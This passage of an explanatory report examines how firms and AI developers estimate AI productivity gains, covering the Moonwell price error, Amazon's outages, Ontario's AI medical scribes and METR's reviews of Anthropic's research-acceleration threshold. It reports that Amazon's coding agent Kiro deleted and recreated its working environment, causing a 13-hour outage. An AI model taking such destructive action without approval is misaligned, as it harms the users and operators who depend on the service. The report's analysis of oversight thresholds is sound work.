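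For office workers, the evidence is less direct. Employees in Workday's survey lost time correcting AI output, which implies that many check it, but people correct only the mistakes they notice. In Ontario's public service, unapproved websites made up 94% of staff's use of generative AI between April and August 2025, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Only 3% of the 55,000 staff had completed the optional training in responsible AI use. These figures suggest weak controls, but they don't show how often staff checked the answers.

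There is even less evidence that job cuts reduce checking. The newsletter Last Week in AWS argues that having colleagues review AI-generated changes requires the people Amazon has been laying off. That is plausible, but testing it would require records of how thoroughly Amazon's engineers reviewed code before and after the layoffs.

An organization that is short of reviewers can also accept less work instead of checking it less. Michels and colleagues describe how Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after worthless AI-generated ones overwhelmed the maintainers. The Rust programming language project banned "vibecoded" contributions, meaning code that developers get from an AI and don't read. But the proposed mechanism depends on managers who think delay is expensive, and a volunteer project loses no sales when it turns work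 away.

### A price error that passed several reviews

Moonwell is an automated cryptocurrency lending service. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as security for a loan of another, and if the security loses too much value, other users can repay the debt and take the security. Moonwell therefore needs accurate prices, which it gets from a component called an oracle.

A faulty change to Moonwell's price oracle valued the token cbETH at just over a dollar, when its market price was about $2,200. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH and that Moonwell was left with $1.8 million of bad debt. A Moonwell contributor had submitted the change with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

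Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the change had passed AI review, human review and a vote by the project's governing members. A compulsory five-day waiting period, presumably meant as a safeguard, then prevented a quick correction. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* adds that a security auditor who first blamed Claude later said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. A different pricing error had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million in November 2025.

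Comparing the new price with the market price would have revealed an error of roughly a factor of 2,000. An automatic test that cost $2,000 to write would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1.8 million loss by just over 0.1 percentage points. Moonwell would have needed this test however much time AI was saving its developers, and the failure can't be traced to an inflated productivity estimate. The case is better evidence that several reviews can miss a simple mistake when none of them includes the right test.

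### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website failed several times in one week in March 2026. One outage lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note for a meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and said that safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and found that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

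Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to have a wider effect than it should have. Even by this account, checking the advice against current information might have prevented the incident. A company that reviews only AI-written code would miss this kind of error.

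An earlier outage fits the idea of reduced checking more closely. The Decoder describes a report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage in a service for managing cloud costs. An employee said engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can do much more damage when it has too many permissions and nobody approves its actions.

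After the March outages, Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset", according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Either way, the outages drew managers' attention to reliability, which is expected when a company bears much of the cost of its own failures. This doesn't establish that Amazon had overestimated AI's benefits or reduced checking because of them.

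### AI scribes in Ontario

Researchers have estimated how much time AI medical scribes save, and auditors have examined how Ontario's government chose them. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health care providers could buy scribes. CJME reports that supporters promoted the tools as a way to reduce doctors' administrative work. More than 5,000 physicians have joined the program, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

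In the study of five American health institutions described earlier, clinicians who adopted scribes spent only 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, that saves 48 seconds per patient. This figure probably accounts for some time spent correcting drafts, but if catching the remaining errors took another minute per patient, the doctor would lose a net four minutes a day.

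The Auditor General of Ontario found that Supply Ontario gave the accuracy of medical notes 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, in the second stage of its selection process. Vendors needed 371 points and had no minimum score for any single criterion, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, security controls and bias controls and still reached 437 points. Vendors also produced their test notes without supervision, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, although they had to declare that they had not edited the notes.

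Medical professionals compared the notes with two simulated consultations. Notes from 12 of the 20 approved systems named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine systems invented information. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Each system processed only two recordings, so the share of systems that made an error is not a reliable estimate of how often scribe notes contain that error in ordinary use.

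Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was not news that scribes from 2024 made things up, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organization, also reports that the findings apply to tools available up to summer 2025. Newer scribes may well be more accurate. But while doctors received guidelines telling them to review the notes, the scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended adding this confirmation. It would create a record of the review, but a busy doctor could still confirm the review without reading the notes.

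Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), written by doctors, describes the agency's reliance on vendors' self-reported information as the most significant finding. The same concern applies to any private buyer that accepts a vendor's figures for both time savings and accuracy.

The Ontario case involved weak testing and widespread adoption, but it doesn't show that hopes of saving time caused the weak testing. The most heavily weighted criterion, at 30%, was the vendor's presence in Ontario, which has little to do with productivity. Tech Newsday says there were no reported cases of patient harm, but a doctor who acts on a wrong note may never trace the mistake to the scribe.

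### Competition when estimates are accurate

Firms might deploy too early even if they knew exactly what AI was worth to them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, every firm will expand its output after a productivity gain, even though all firms and workers would be better off if none did. The model is about working hours in a market with fixed total revenue, but the same logic can apply to testing.

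In the earlier example, a month of testing costs a firm $0.3 million and avoids $0.6 million of harm. Now suppose it has one rival with the same costs, and a firm that launches first takes $0.5 million of profit from the other. The table shows the firm's result, not counting what the system earns:

| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | −$0.3 million | −$0.8 million |
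| Firm launches now | −$0.1 million | −$0.6 million |

The firm is $0.2 million better off if it launches now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and lose $0.6 million each. If both had tested, each would have lost $0.3 million.

This result depends on how much profit the first firm to launch can take from the other. If that amount is less than $0.3 million, both firms do better by testing. An inflated estimate can start a race that accurate figures would have prevented. For example, if each firm could take only $0.2 million from the other but both believe the figure is $0.5 million, both will launch early. Many corporate growth leaders reported fearing new competitors, which makes such a race plausible but doesn't show that anyone shortened testing because of that fear.

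Firms that compete repeatedly may also hold back from launching early. If an early launch leads the rival to launch early from then on, a firm gains $0.2 million once and loses $0.3 million in every later round. Dasdan gives an exact condition under which such a threat can keep firms from launching early. The threat works less well if firms can't see how much testing their rivals do.

Liability can also change the decision. If legal claims raise a firm's expected loss on an untested launch from $0.6 million to $1 million, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Banks that hold back AI agents because they could be liable for unwanted purchases seem to be responding to this incentive. But if customers bear most of the harm and the firm expects to pay only $0.1 million, it has a reason to skip testing even without a rival.

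Disappointing returns should also slow deployment, because a firm that finds a smaller gain has less to lose by waiting. Kikuchi estimated a fall in banks' return on equity, which would weaken the case for hurrying. Kikuchi also finds that adoption at one bank went with higher returns at similar banks, the opposite of what we would expect if early adopters were mainly taking their rivals' profits. Both results rely on Kikuchi's rough method of identifying adopters, so they are weak evidence against a race.

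A firm with low returns could instead be tempted to save money on checking. The coding agent in an earlier example cost $12,000 a year per developer and needed to raise output by 6% to break even. If $5,000 of that cost was for checking, a firm that measured a gain of only 4%, worth $8,000, could turn a $4,000 loss into an apparent $1,000 profit by dropping the checks. The profit would be real only if the errors the checks would have caught cost less than $1,000 a year per developer.

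## How AI developers estimate their own speed-up

Companies that build AI models, unlike other firms, need to know for safety reasons how much their current models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If that research goes much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, so developers use productivity estimates to judge whether they have reached set thresholds that require stronger safeguards.

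Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

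An overestimate could distort an AI developer's spending and hiring, as it could at any other firm, and could also make the developer adopt expensive safeguards too early. An underestimate could let it cross the threshold for those safeguards without knowing. A developer therefore can't be cautious just by assuming that its staff exaggerate their speed-up.

### Four figures from one company

Anthropic's staff and executives gave very different figures during 2026. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff estimated productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a model) gave a gain of about four times, also based on a staff survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported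 that engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The surveys recorded perceived gains in people's own work, the code count measured one kind of output, and Amodei was estimating the effect on the whole company's progress. Even the word "productivity" could mean several things in the surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, lists some possible meanings of a fourfold gain:

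- AI is as useful as letting everyone work four hours for each hour that passes.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many similar staff.
- The work people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first meaning is worth more than the second, because a larger team has to coordinate. The third is the speed gain on tasks that people chose to do with AI, so it can be much larger than the value gain. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the survey question or made clear how much it believed the answer. Redwood's guess for the first meaning was about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

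Redwood Research also proposed a formula for converting faster staff into faster progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up research by the same amount. Some progress also comes from training larger models, which needs no new ideas. If computing power stays on its usual path:

research speed = (labor speed-up)^0.55

overall progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

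| Labor speed-up | Overall progress, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.2 times |
| 2 times (median in the Opus 4.6 survey) | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Mythos survey) | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 40 times | 5.4 times |

The first row is close to Amodei's 15% to 20%, although he gave that figure before the Mythos survey. The second row is higher, but a company could easily have staff who feel twice as productive and models that improve only 20% or 30% faster.

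The exponent of 0.55 is also a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold labor speed-up would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, so the Mythos figure could be far below a doubling or already above it.

Anthropic's system card concluded that the company was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research put the requirement at about 5.3-fold and said that a model from the AI Futures Project implied about eightfold. Anthropic's figure might be reasonable if the survey measured only a general impression. But Anthropic had not published the reasoning behind its conversion, and the conversion affected the conclusion more than whether staff were twice or four times as productive.

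### What eight times as much code implies

The code count doesn't depend on memory, and Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so the count should have less of the problem Amazon had with its leaderboard. But Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. A company about to sell shares benefits from reporting a large speed-up, though one that wants to stay below a risk threshold has the opposite incentive.

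Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with the rest of their work, then in the simplest economic model their total output grows by the square root of the factor by which their code grows. Eight times the code would therefore give 2.83 times the output.

That model assumes people still spend half their time coding. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they will spend less time on it, and if it can replace other work they will spend more. Kwa shows that this makes surprisingly little difference to the answer:

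| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the first row, coding must have become extremely fast for people to produce so much code in so little time, and they gain by spending the saved hours on other work. In the last row, coding has sped up much less, but people do far more of it. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, total code could at most double, so an eightfold rise rules out such a bottleneck, as long as people divide their time sensibly.

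The result is more sensitive to how much of the job was originally coding. Kwa assumes half, but the simplest model gives exactly 2 times if it was a third and only 1.7 times if it was a quarter.

A line of new code may also be worth less than a line of old code. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for the tasks they completed. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 times. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an output gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and it more than tripled in the next six months.

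Some of the extra code may be for Cadillac tasks. Kwa's colleagues at METR had AI build a tool to show how a project's tasks depended on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also write code with AI because they enjoy it. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

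This may be consistent with Anthropic's statement that it was well short of doubling its progress, because in Redwood Research's formula, a labor speed-up of 2.5 times makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and METR has reviewed the parts on automated research. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic's models did so well on its research tasks that the tasks could no longer establish the limits of the models' abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgment therefore rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

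In its May 2026 review, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Even a unanimous "no" from 16 people would be weak evidence, because up to a fifth of similar staff could still think "yes" at 95% confidence. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

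METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so, although it had been publicly available for some time. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic said in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks. METR also read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed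 this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A threshold turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or no. Suppose the threshold is a twofold speed-up and a company's best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3. The company can truthfully report that its best estimate is below the threshold, even though there is about a 47% chance that the true figure is above it.

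METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It saw test scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa reports, neither asked for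 nor received access to try them.

In this study, METR measured how fast the models were improving rather than how much faster people worked. It compared growth before and after October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

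That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa says most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

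Most of the METR team concluded, partly from other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

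METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A company that wrongly credited AI with gains from hiring might stop recruiting the people responsible for them.

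Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

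Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The central estimate is about two and the range is wide, so the published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

### When staff exaggerate and progress still doubles

In October Anthropic's staff also voted in informal Slack polls, using emoji reactions. On average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if staff did work 12 times as fast, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because experiments would still take just as long to run.

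Redwood Research's formula implies that staff need to be about 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress. If staff were that much faster in October, they overstated their speed-up by more than a factor of two, but Anthropic was still at its threshold. In that case, anyone who had dismissed the polls because people overestimate their own speed would have missed the acceleration.

Some well-informed skeptics seem to have underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

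Cotra argues that the staff may not have exaggerated much. As research speeds up, people use up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labor. She estimates that researchers might now need a speed-up of about ten times to sustain a doubled pace of progress, and notes that this is close to the 12 in the polls. The match is limited evidence that the staff were right, because she also considers much higher and much lower figures plausible, and staff could have arrived at 12 for reasons unrelated to their true speed.

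A change in training methods, rather than AI assistance, is also a plausible cause of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing the research, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of training. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the best models overall should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

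METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed much of the fast progress in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. In principle, results from later models could help show which explanation is right. A one-time change in training should raise the pace of progress once and then leave it steady, whereas increasing help from AI should keep raising it. But if Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, even a steady pace could require increasing help from AI.

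dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's data and found that a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted quite well too. Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than its predecessors, so part of the apparent acceleration could be a step that won't repeat. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, and dprkay's version includes some of each.

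### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting publisher, notes that the model's official documentation lists the company's two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. It estimates about a 31% chance that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

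In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive promoting new models has reason to make such a claim. The lab's pace may also have changed since the October report, though a few weeks is a short time to establish a new trend.

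The two statements could also both be correct. Suppose the lab's index used to rise by ten points a year, but would now rise by only six without AI because the easy ideas are gone. If AI adds four points, the index still rises by ten. AI then accounts for 40% of the lab's progress, although the trend has not changed.

A threshold based on acceleration, like the one in Anthropic's policy, compares current progress with an earlier rate. A developer in this position would stay below it even as AI took over more of its research. To notice the change, the developer would have to estimate how fast it would be progressing without AI, or track how much of the research its staff could still do themselves.
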